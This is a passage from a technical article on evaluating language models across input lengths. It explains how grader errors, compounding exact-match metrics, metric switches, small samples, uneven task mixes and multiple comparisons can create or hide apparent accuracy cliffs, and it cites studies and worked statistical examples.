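A grader that becomes too lenient along a sweep can instead hide a real decline. The table below uses invented data for two models, with every run graded. Model A is equally accurate at every size, but the grader rejects none of its correct answers at the first size and 40% at the last. Model B becomes less accurate along the sweep, but the grader accepts 10% of its wrong answers at the first size and 80% at the last.

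| Problem size | A, true accuracy | A, score | B, true accuracy | B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 80% | 84% |
| 3 | 90% | 72% | 65% | 79% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% | 45% | 78% |
| 5 | 90% | 54% | 20% | 84% |

Anyone reading only the scores would worry about the wrong model. An acceptance rate of 80% is extreme, but some real grading faults do begin at a particular size. *Checking the Checkers* describes a grader that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. In a counting test, that grader would start accepting off-by-one errors, which are typical in counting, once the counts reached five digits. Grading code with tests can have a similar effect if the tasks grow but the number of tests does not.

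### Grading the stored outputs again

If the harness has saved the full outputs, the evaluator can investigate a suspected grading error without generating new ones, by scoring the same outputs with a second grader at every point of the sweep. If the drop in scores shrinks, either the first grader caused some of it or the second grader is more lenient with outputs past the drop.

The second grader should work differently from the first, because two rule-based extractors may overlook the same answers. A model judge is a useful check on an extractor, but model judges can also share errors. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), all three models tested made the same error on 89 answers. One model wrongly accepted 44 answers and wrongly rejected 125, while another made 77 errors of each kind.

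Agreement among answers is least reliable on hard questions. When two models in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when all eight answers to a medical question agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time on a standard exam and 79.0% of the time on a much harder one. Yue and Vance's models were nearly always right when they agreed on an answer that contradicted the key, but that result may not hold on harder tests.

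People therefore have to label some answers by hand. The evaluator draws random samples of passes and of failures from both sides of the drop, and the labellers should not know which side an answer came from or what verdict it received. If S is the score, p the share of sampled passes that are really correct and q the share of sampled failures that are really correct, the corrected accuracy is

S p + (1 − S) q

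Suppose the score falls from 80% to 45%, and labellers check 50 passes and 50 failures from before the drop and the same number from after it. All the sampled passes are correct, but so are 5 of the sampled failures from before the drop and 20 from after it. The corrected accuracies are 82% and 67%, so the drop shrinks from 35 points to 15. With only 50 failures in the sample, the 67% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Sampling only failures would miss false acceptances, and sampling only before or only after the drop would not show whether the error rate had changed.

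Labellers should solve each item before they see the answer key, or they may repeat its mistakes. Solving hard items takes expertise, and even Yue and Vance left six questions unresolved.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests graders without labellers. It rewrites correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and submits them for grading, so every rejection is an error. It counts crashes separately, because a grader that crashes on a wrong answer has not correctly rejected it. An evaluator can apply the same method to the answer keys at each point of a sweep to see whether the grader rejects a larger share of them as the answers grow. The method cannot detect a wrong key, because a rewritten version of that key still matches the original.

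## Metrics that turn gradual change into a cliff

A curve can show a cliff even when no input is truncated, every answer finishes and the grader makes no mistakes. Most benchmarks give each answer a single all-or-nothing score, however many steps it took. In the cup game, a model that follows 199 swaps correctly but misreads one can get the same zero as a model that guessed wrong.

### One mark for many steps

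Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and the answer counts only if every step is right. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is

S = pⁿ

If a model has a 0.99 chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, and earns credit only when every step is right, its expected score is 0.904 at 10 steps, 0.366 at 100 and about 0.00004 at 1,000, even though it is equally reliable at each step in all three cases.

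On a linear axis this curve has no cliff, because it falls fastest at the start and then flattens. But evaluators often double the length at each test point and plot the results on a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling the same width. This stretches the short lengths into a plateau and squeezes the longer ones into a steep slope.

| Steps | Accuracy per step | Score | At least 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
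| 10 | 99% | 90.4% | Yes |
| 20 | 99% | 81.8% | Yes |
| 40 | 99% | 66.9% | No |
| 80 | 99% | 44.8% | No |
| 160 | 99% | 20.0% | No |
| 320 | 99% | 4.0% | No |

A pass threshold makes the change look even sharper. A chart that shows only whether the model scores at least 80% goes from a pass at 20 steps to a fail at 40, although the score fell by only 15 points.

If the error rate per step is constant, doubling the number of steps squares the score. A score of S therefore falls by S − S², which is at most 25 points, when S is 0.5. If the number of steps increases tenfold, the limit is about 70 points. Both limits hold even if some items are harder than others, because they apply to each item separately. A bigger drop needs another explanation, such as an error rate that rises with length, a fault in the evaluation, or chance.

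Tiny differences in p also produce large differences in how many steps a model can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that the score falls to a chosen level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. They asked models to look up numbers in a list and add them in one reply, and searched for the longest sum each model got right at least 80% of the time. The longest sum had 2,176 numbers for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If errors were independent, those lengths would imply accuracies per step of 99.990% and 99.948%, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold gap in length.

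### When errors are not independent

A model that corrects its mistakes can complete much longer tasks than the formula predicts. If it corrects a share c of them, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error is (1 − p)(1 − c). When p is 0.99 and c is 0.9, that chance is 0.1%, and the score at 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the correctness of a long text depends on a few decisive tokens, and that errors elsewhere do little harm. If a 1,000-token answer depended on 20 decisions, each 99% reliable, it would be right 82% of the time. Assuming that all 1,000 tokens had to be right, each with 99% reliability, would imply almost certain failure.

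Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but also got worse when it contained errors.

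Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so the effect isn't an architectural limit. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well. Rechecking helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner and made the later collapse sharper.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found real cliffs that compounding alone can't explain. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repetitive tasks such as adding long numbers or shifting every letter of a string by one place. A constant error rate failed to fit any of their 19 curves. Accuracy stayed high and then collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps, depending on the model and task. They describe the curves with

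S = exp(−β₀ n αⁿ⁻¹)

where β₀ is the basic error rate per step and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each step added to the task. The fitted values of α were between 1.003 and 1.10. Even such small growth can produce a cliff. With invented values of β₀ = 0.0001 and α = 1.05, the score is 95% at 50 steps, 29% at 100 and zero at 200.

The researchers left out replies they couldn't parse, which made up as much as 9% of the total for some models and occurred mostly at long lengths. Counting them as wrong moved the collapse by 5% at most. A more serious concern is that each prompt contained ten problems, which made the reply ten times as long as any one answer. The collapse might come later with one problem per prompt. Three other formulas with a rising error rate fit the data about as well. Attention inspired the researchers' explanation, but they say the mechanism remains unknown.

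*LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long procedural outputs, used models' results on outputs of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to predict their performance at longer lengths, assuming a constant error rate. Models generally did worse than predicted, though Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the prediction on two tasks.

On software tasks, by contrast, agents' error rates seem to fall as a task goes on. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each agent completes half the time. The length an agent completes 80% of the time was four to six times shorter. With a constant error rate, it would be only about three times shorter, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord, who had proposed the constant rate, later concluded that the rate falls during a task.

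*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a curve can't support that conclusion. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. At lengths where agents fail nearly all the hard tasks, they still complete many easy ones, so the average success rate falls more slowly than the curve for any one task. For the type of curve METR fits, a gap of four times or more is compatible with a constant or even rising error rate within each task.

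Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the loss. So p can depend on n from the first step.

### The metric account of emergent abilities

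The best-known argument about metrics and sudden change is about gains in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On many tasks, scores stay near zero as models grow, then rise sharply.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric produces many of the apparent jumps in ability as models grow. Larger models have a steadily lower average error in predicting the next token, so the probability p of getting one token right should rise smoothly. An exact-match metric, which requires all L tokens of an answer to be right, gives a score of about p to the power L. A metric that counts wrong tokens gives about L(1 − p), which changes as gradually as p does. For a five-digit answer with one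 token per digit, raising p from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 lifts the exact-match score from 8% to 17%, 33% and 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.0 to 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden. The researchers had four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When the whole answer had to be right, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the correct answer, and the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test problems and found that the small models' accuracy was low but above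 chance, where a smaller test had suggested zero.

On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the cases that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent were scored by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose, for example by giving an image classifier credit only if it labelled several images in a row correctly. They acknowledge that token errors aren't independent, and they don't claim that models can never gain an ability suddenly.

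In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies that people often want an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He also shows BIG-Bench tasks where metrics that give partial credit jump at the same model size as the strict metric. To answer the complaint about logarithmic axes, he replots one result on a linear axis, and the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible.

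Later experiments support him on some tasks. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their loss, the average error in predicting text during training. On MMLU, the four-option academic test, models scored about 25%, no better than guessing, until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores improved. The turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy.

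Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that luck in training can produce a jump. They reset part of a small Qwen model at random 80 times and retrained each copy on the same mixture of text. When MMLU data made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near 0% because it hadn't learned the answer format and one scoring 25% or above. The split remained under a continuous measure of error. If a study trains only one model at each size, its results may therefore include a failure at one size and a success at the next, and show a jump even though the chance of success changed only gradually.

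*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt switches in behaviour during training even when it measures the probabilities of right and wrong answers. The choice of metric evidently explains some sudden gains but not others, as the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes.

### Applying the argument to sudden losses

Schaeffer and colleagues compared different models on the same task, whereas a sweep over length tests one model on tasks of different lengths. The same compounding arithmetic applies to both. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that GPT-3's accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

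The argument for expecting smooth change underneath rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. Those laws don't cover input length, so accuracy per step could still drop suddenly at some length.

Compounding also requires many steps that all have to be right. If a model must find one sentence in a long document and reply with a single word, there may be few steps where errors can compound. In that case, requiring an exact match can't explain a fall from 90% to 30%.

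Even where compounding explains the whole drop, Wei's point about users still applies. Someone who needs 200 correct steps from a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get them about 13% of the time, and the benchmark score predicts this accurately. The score is misleading only when it is taken as evidence that the model's per-step accuracy is lower in long tasks.

An evaluator who has saved the outputs can score them step by step and see whether accuracy per step also falls. When the task is to keep a running total, one early mistake makes every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues check whether each update is correct given the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the outputs contain only final answers, the evaluator can plot the logarithm of the score against the number of steps. A constant rate of independent errors gives a straight line. A line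 that bends downward suggests that errors become more frequent, provided the earlier checks have ruled out other faults.

### Different metrics along one curve

An evaluator may also change the metric partway through a sweep, often because longer inputs come from a different dataset. They might use exact match for short inputs and F1, text overlap or a model judge for long ones. F1 gives partial credit by combining the share of items in the model's answer that are correct with the share of all correct items that the answer includes.

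In the invented example below, the model has to list five facts from a document. At every length it finds each fact with probability 0.9 and never adds a false one. The evaluator uses F1 up to 32,000 tokens and exact match after that.

| Input length (tokens) | Facts found | F1 | Exact match | Plotted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 90% | 94% | 59% | 94% |
| 16,000 | 90% | 94% | 59% | 94% |
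| 32,000 | 90% | 94% | 59% | 94% |
| 64,000 | 90% | 94% | 59% | 59% |
| 128,000 | 90% | 94% | 59% | 59% |

The plotted score falls by 35 points although the model has not changed. Switching from exact match to F1 has the opposite effect, because F1 is never lower than exact match on the same answer. If the model found 90% of the facts in short documents and 45% in long ones, this switch would produce a score of 59% for both and hide the decline.

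Text-overlap scores can also mislead because a good summary may score far below 100% if it uses different words from the reference summary. An evaluator who moves from one-word answers to summaries may therefore see a large drop even if the summaries are excellent. Overlap scores can also fall sharply as the error rate per token rises. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a common overlap score, ROUGE-L-Sum, did so between error rates of 5% and 10%.

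Chance levels can change along a curve too. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions and guesses the rest. It scores 75% with two options per question and 62.5% with four, so a sweep whose longer items have more options will show a decline. If c is the score from guessing, the correction is

(S − c) / (1 − c)

which gives 50% in both cases.

### Separating baseline ability from the effect of length

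A model may score low on long inputs either because it is weak at the task or because it handles length poorly. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes by first measuring each model on short inputs. The benchmark has eight tasks, including question answering, summarising and counting passages. For most tasks, it surrounds the relevant text with other articles to reach the required length. It also drops questions that a model can answer without seeing the text.

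The baseline B is the average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, lengths that fall within most of the tested models' original training range. The score at a longer length l, which the researchers call LongScore, is the relative change from that baseline:

LongScore = (S(l) − B) / B

The table shows four open models, with averages over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Baseline | Average score | Average LongScore |
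|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

The models rank in the same order by average score as by baseline, so the average mostly reflects how good they already were on short texts. LongScore moves Llama 3.1 8B to first place, which is informative because that model kept more of its ability than the Qwen models did. But LongScore also places Llama 3.2 1B above Qwen2.5-14B, which scored twice as high on long inputs, so the ranking would badly mislead someone choosing a model for long documents.

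Relative scores are unreliable when the baseline is low. Yang and colleagues warn that they can fluctuate widely for weak models. A random error of three points changes LongScore by 5 percentage points if the baseline is 60 and by 30 if it is 10. Guessing also distorts the score. On a four-option test, a model that falls from 30 to the chance level of 25 has lost all its measurable ability, but its LongScore is only −17%. A model that falls from 90 to 70 gets −22% and looks less robust. A model that guesses at every length gets zero, which indicates no decline. Reports should therefore give the raw scores and the chance level beside any relative score.

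Dividing by the baseline doesn't remove faults in the setup either. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the score of Llama 3 8B, which has an 8,000-token window, fell from 37.1 at 8,000 tokens to 1.5 at 16,000. After they changed its position settings, it scored 25.3 at 16,000 tokens and stayed at roughly that level until the longest inputs, where it fell to 1.6. This change raised its average LongScore from −80% to −42%.

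### How often performance changes smoothly

Task performance does not always change smoothly as models improve, so a break in the trend does not necessarily come from the metric. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of models of many sizes, and checked whether task scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the models' loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) came close. On the others, scores jumped, rose and fell, got worse as the models improved, were too noisy, or showed no clear trend.

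Small changes in setup could also change the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, different prompts and different model designs, so it's unclear which difference mattered. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues excluded another test, SIQA, because one version of an evaluation harness had wrong answer keys.

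These results describe how scores change from model to model, so they give no basis for applying the 39% to sweeps of input length. They still weaken any argument that relies only on the shape of a curve, because an uneven curve may accurately reflect uneven performance, and a smooth one may depend on setup choices that another evaluator would make differently.

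## Sample sizes, spacing and task mix along a sweep

The choice of test items and lengths can also produce a cliff. If each point on a curve uses only a few items, chance alone can move a score by thirty points. If the tested lengths are far apart, or the items differ from one length to the next, the plotted line suggests a shape that the measurements don't support.

### Why long inputs get few items

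At a constant price per token, an input of 512,000 tokens costs 64 times as much to run as one of 8,000. Very long documents are also scarce, and someone has to read them to write and check the questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost about $2 million to produce. These constraints limit the number of long test items, and failed runs reduce it further.

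The total size of a benchmark is a poor guide to the number of samples at any one point. Arjmandi's 240 BABILong samples come to only 20 for each combination of task and length.

### Drops that happen by chance

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% at every length. If it is tested on ten items at one length, it will get five or fewer right about 3.3% of the time. An evaluator who tests five such models on three tasks has 15 results at that length. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of them is 50% or less is 1 − (1 − 0.033)¹⁵, or about 39%.

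| Items per result | Chance that one result is 50% or less | Chance that at least one of 15 is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 39% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 0.3% |

These figures treat the 80% accuracy at shorter lengths as known. If the neighbouring point also has only ten items, its sampling error makes a false drop more likely. When both points have a true accuracy of 80%, there is a 7.8% chance of measuring a drop of 30 percentage points or more.

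A chance drop in the middle of a sweep usually disappears at the next length. The last length has no later point to check against, and it often has the fewest items. The simplest remedy is to run new items at that length and score only those, because a model whose true accuracy is 80% is unlikely to score so low twice.

An evaluator can also work out the required number of items beforehand. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in true accuracy from a₁ to a₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and different items at each length, each point needs about

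n = 7.85 × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes about 36 items at each length, while detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and calculates that detecting a three-percentage-point difference takes 969 questions. With the correlation he assumes between the models' scores, 0.5, the formula actually gives about 727, but either number is far more than most sweeps have at one length.

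### Error bars for small samples

The usual 95% interval for a score S on n right-or-wrong items is

S ± 1.96 √(S(1 − S)/n)

Miller recommends this kind of error bar. It relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title), under which averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve.

The approximation is inaccurate when a test has few items. The formula estimates the spread from the observed score, so a model that gets every item right or every item wrong has an error bar of zero width. When the score is near 0% or 100%, the bar can also extend past that limit. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics contest. They also simulated evaluations with a known true accuracy. Even with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time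 did so only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates the spread by repeatedly resampling the data, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. Wilson's method looks for every true accuracy that is compatible with the observed score, and calculates the spread from that accuracy instead of from the score. With z = 1.96, the interval is

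[S + z²/2n ± z √(S(1 − S)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% |
| 40 of 50 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 9 of 30 | 14% to 46% | 17% to 48% |

The Wilson intervals for 8 of 10 and 5 of 10 overlap widely, so those two scores are weak evidence of a drop. Verma's tracking scores at 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, in the last two rows, are much too far apart for chance to explain.

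Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than it seems. Miller advises that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual method at that size. A single length in a sweep rarely has that many questions, so the Wilson interval is the better default there.

Both formulas assume that the items are independent, which is often false when several questions concern the same document. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. In a sweep, fifty questions about five long documents may provide little more information than five independent questions. The standard correction for such groups was unreliable in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations when there was little data, so reports should at least give the number of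 documents alongside the number of questions.

If long documents are scarce, an evaluator can have the model answer each question several times. This reduces the randomness from the model's answers but not from which questions were available. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

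### Gaps between the tested lengths

Verma also ran the tracking task at 8,000 tokens but omitted the result because two summaries of the raw data disagreed. Accuracy may therefore have declined steadily between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, or collapsed at 15,000. A chart that joins the two points with a straight line shows a steady decline that the data do not support.

Testing a few more lengths would quickly narrow the range. An evaluator could test 8,000 tokens and then, if the model fails there, 4,000, which would place the crossing within a single doubling of length. But near the pass mark, a model can easily pass or fail a small sample by chance and send the search in the wrong direction, so these extra lengths need more test items than the others.

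The same problem affects claims about "effective context", the length up to which a model works well, as opposed to the length it accepts. Verma defines it as the longest tested length at which the score stays at or above a chosen threshold, for a stated task, metric and set of operating conditions. If the tested lengths are far apart, he reports the last passing length and the first failing length as a bracket. If the model passes at every length, he reports "at least" the longest one tested.

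By this definition, a model's effective context depends on the task and the threshold. With a threshold of 85%, Qwen3-8B's is at least 28,000 tokens for finding four planted strings and for identifying the most common words in a text, but between 2,000 and 16,000 for tracking. Raising the threshold to 95% lowers the common-words result to between 16,000 and 28,000, because the model got 29 of 30 right at 16,000 tokens and 27 of 30 at 28,000.

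A score of 27 out of 30 is 90%, but its Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%, so it does not establish that true accuracy is above 85%. With 30 items, only a perfect score puts the whole interval above 85%.

### Different items at different lengths

Scores can also fall because the longer documents come with harder questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of simple lookup questions and 50% of questions that require combining several passages, whatever the document's length. If lookup questions make up four-fifths of the questions on short documents and one-fifth of those on long documents, the score falls from 82% to 58%.

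The remedy is to score each question type separately, then average the types with the same weights at every length. Equal weights would give 70% at both lengths in this example. This works only if all the lengths include every type, and it cannot correct for differences between the documents. If the short documents are news articles and the long ones are company accounts, the sweep varies the subject and style along with the length.

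Liu and colleagues found, as Arjmandi notes, that models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long text than from its ends. A program that builds test items may place the relevant facts differently as the items get longer, without its author noticing.

This happened in one of Verma's own tests. He hid several facts in a long text and counted a trial as correct only if the model recalled all of them. The model succeeded in 25% of trials with four facts and 85% with eight, although adding facts should make the task harder. If the model had recalled each fact independently and equally well, 25% with four facts would imply about 6% with eight.

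Verma found that the placement rule put more of the facts near the end of the text when there were eight, and more of them in less favourable positions when there were four. He discarded the result and built a new test with fixed positions and exact scoring. On the new test, with four facts, the model got all 30 trials right at every length up to 28,000 tokens.

He caught the fault because the result made no sense. If the rule had favoured the four-fact version instead, recall would have fallen as facts were added. That would have looked like an ordinary limit on how much the model can retrieve, and he might have had no reason to inspect the placement.

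Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a more balanced design in *WITNESSGYM*, a benchmark in which a coding agent receives a Java project with a planted bug and has to write a test that exposes it. They measured length as the number of different functions that run on the way to the bug, grouped into four ranges from 1–40 to 121–150. They also disguised each bug by rewriting the code around it 1, 3, 5 or 10 times. To study length, they chose 25 cases for each of the 16 combinations of length range and number of rewrites, or 400 in total. Every case had the same type of bug, and cases with the same number of rewrites had the same sequence of rewrites.

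Each length had the same number of cases and the same mix of rewrites, so neither can explain a difference between lengths. Success still fell with length for all six agents. When the agents also received a list of the functions involved, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 80% in the shortest range to 52% in the longest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 76% to 40%.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than a sample of 400 cases would normally provide. The full benchmark's 1,300 cases come from only 201 sets of executed functions, so many cases are closely related. All six agents also worked on the same cases, so long cases that happened to be unusually hard would have lowered every agent's score. Each success rate by length should be based on 100 cases, but all 48 published rates are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 cases. GPT-5.4's 28-point drop would be more than four standard errors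 with 100 cases per length, but only about two with 25. Runs that exceeded a time limit also counted as failures, which may have affected long cases more.

### The same items at every length

Balancing the task mix still leaves different items at each length. A paired design uses the same items at every length, for example by adding irrelevant text to each question. If the questions happen to be hard, the whole curve is then lower, instead of just one point.

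Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. If A and B are the two lengths, SE is the standard error of each score and ρ is the correlation between the scores on individual items, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B)

When the two standard errors are equal and ρ is 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with unrelated items. The evaluator would need twice as many unrelated items to get the same precision.

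The analysis has to compare each item's result at the short length with its result at the long length. For right-or-wrong scores, the standard method is McNemar's test, which ignores items with the same result at both lengths. It counts b, the items that were right when short and wrong when long, and c, the items that were wrong when short and right when long. If length made no difference, each changed item would be equally likely to fall in b or c.

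Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 items right at the short length and 30 right at the long one. If 11 items became wrong and 1 became right, an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time (p = 0.006). If 20 became wrong and 10 became right, p is about 0.10. The evidence for a real drop is much stronger in the first case, but readers can't tell the two cases apart if a report gives only the average scores.

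McNemar's test cannot use partial credit, so for scores such as F1 an evaluator can use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It drops the items whose scores did not change, ranks the rest by the size of the change, and compares the total rank of the losses with that of the gains. If length had no effect, the two totals would be about equal. On right-or-wrong scores all the changes are the same size, so the test, like McNemar's, only compares how many items improved and how many got worse.

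Arjmandi used the Wilcoxon test to compare full prompts with shortened versions of the same prompts. He points out that long-context papers often use tests for independent samples, such as the Mann–Whitney test, even when the same items appear at every length. Ignoring this pairing can hide real differences.

He computed his confidence intervals with a bootstrap that kept each item's two scores together, and one of them shows the weakness that Bowyer and colleagues describe. On 50 GraphWalks samples, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score changed by 0.000 under selective cutting, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.000. The interval has no width because every difference in the sample was zero, so resampling could only produce zeros. The result is good evidence against a large effect, but it cannot exclude a small one.

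When items are paired across lengths, an item whose run fails at one length drops out of the comparison, which can bias the remaining pairs. Each natural document also has only one length, so pairing usually requires adding or cutting text, which can itself affect the results.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A curve with eight lengths has seven steps between neighbouring points, so 15 such curves have 105 steps. If an evaluator tests every step at the 5% level and nothing really changes, about five will appear significant, and about half of those will be drops. Someone who picks the steepest drop and tests only that one has still made 105 comparisons, because any of the steps could have been picked.

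Holm's correction, which Arjmandi applied across all the comparisons in his paper, deals with this. With m comparisons, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that is not below its limit and treats it and all larger ones as not significant. With 105 comparisons, the first limit is about 0.0005, so even the stronger example above, with p = 0.006, would not meet it.

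In one of Arjmandi's results, selective cutting raised Claude Haiku 4.5's GraphWalks score by 0.083, with an interval of 0.021 to 0.164. The interval excludes zero, which by itself suggests a real gain, but the corrected p-value was 0.88. The interval and the p-value come from different methods, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

A strict correction also makes real declines easier to miss. An evaluator can make fewer comparisons by choosing them before seeing the data, for example by comparing only the shortest and longest lengths on each curve. With 15 curves, the first limit would then be about 0.003.

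### Averages and easy tests that hide a decline

Pooling items of every length gives a larger sample and a narrower error bar, but it can hide a large decline. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes an AI agent that repeatedly chose new training data for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the total score on LongBench v2 to decide what to try next. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions about documents of 8,000 to 2 million words. After seven rounds, the score had risen from 53.4 to 55.0 and stopped improving. The researchers then split the score by input length.

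| Input length (tokens) | Share of questions | Share of training data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 | 35% | 85% | 68.0 |
| 32,000 to 128,000 | 40% | 12% | 55.0 |
| Over 128,000 | 25% | 3% | 36.8 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 55.0 |

The total equaled the score in the middle range and did not show the 31-point gap between the shortest and longest inputs. That gap is too large to be due to chance, even though the longest group has only about 126 questions. The researchers blamed the gap on the shortage of long training examples. When the agent added more, the score on the longest inputs rose 2.6 points to 39.4, and the total rose to 55.7. The gain on the longest inputs is only about three questions, so it only weakly supports their explanation.

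The paper calls the decline a "context-length cliff", but the split cannot show whether it is sudden, because each range covers a wide span of lengths. The long questions are also about different documents from the short ones. On the longest inputs, the model often used up its 64,000-token output limit without giving a usable answer, and those cases counted as wrong. The longest documents may also have exceeded the evaluation's million-token window. Splitting the score by length revealed a decline that the average had hidden, but finding the cause would take the same checks as for any other cliff.

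A test that is too easy can also hide a decline, because a model can get worse as length increases and still score 100%. An evaluator who ran only Verma's fixed-position retrieval test would have concluded that length had no effect, although the same model's tracking score collapsed.

Retrieval tests can also miss the effects of serving settings. Verma stored the model's records of past tokens at lower numerical precision to save memory. Accuracy on a short-context task fell from 91.95% to 90.78%, though results from different random seeds overlapped, so the loss may not be real. A test with one hidden fact at 8,000 tokens gave perfect scores at both precisions, but it had too few hard items to detect a loss of that size.

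Evaluators therefore need tasks on which the model's short-input score is well above chance but below 100%. Verma recommends including the hardest operation that the intended use requires, with retrieval as a minimum.

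## The dispute over reasoning collapse on puzzles

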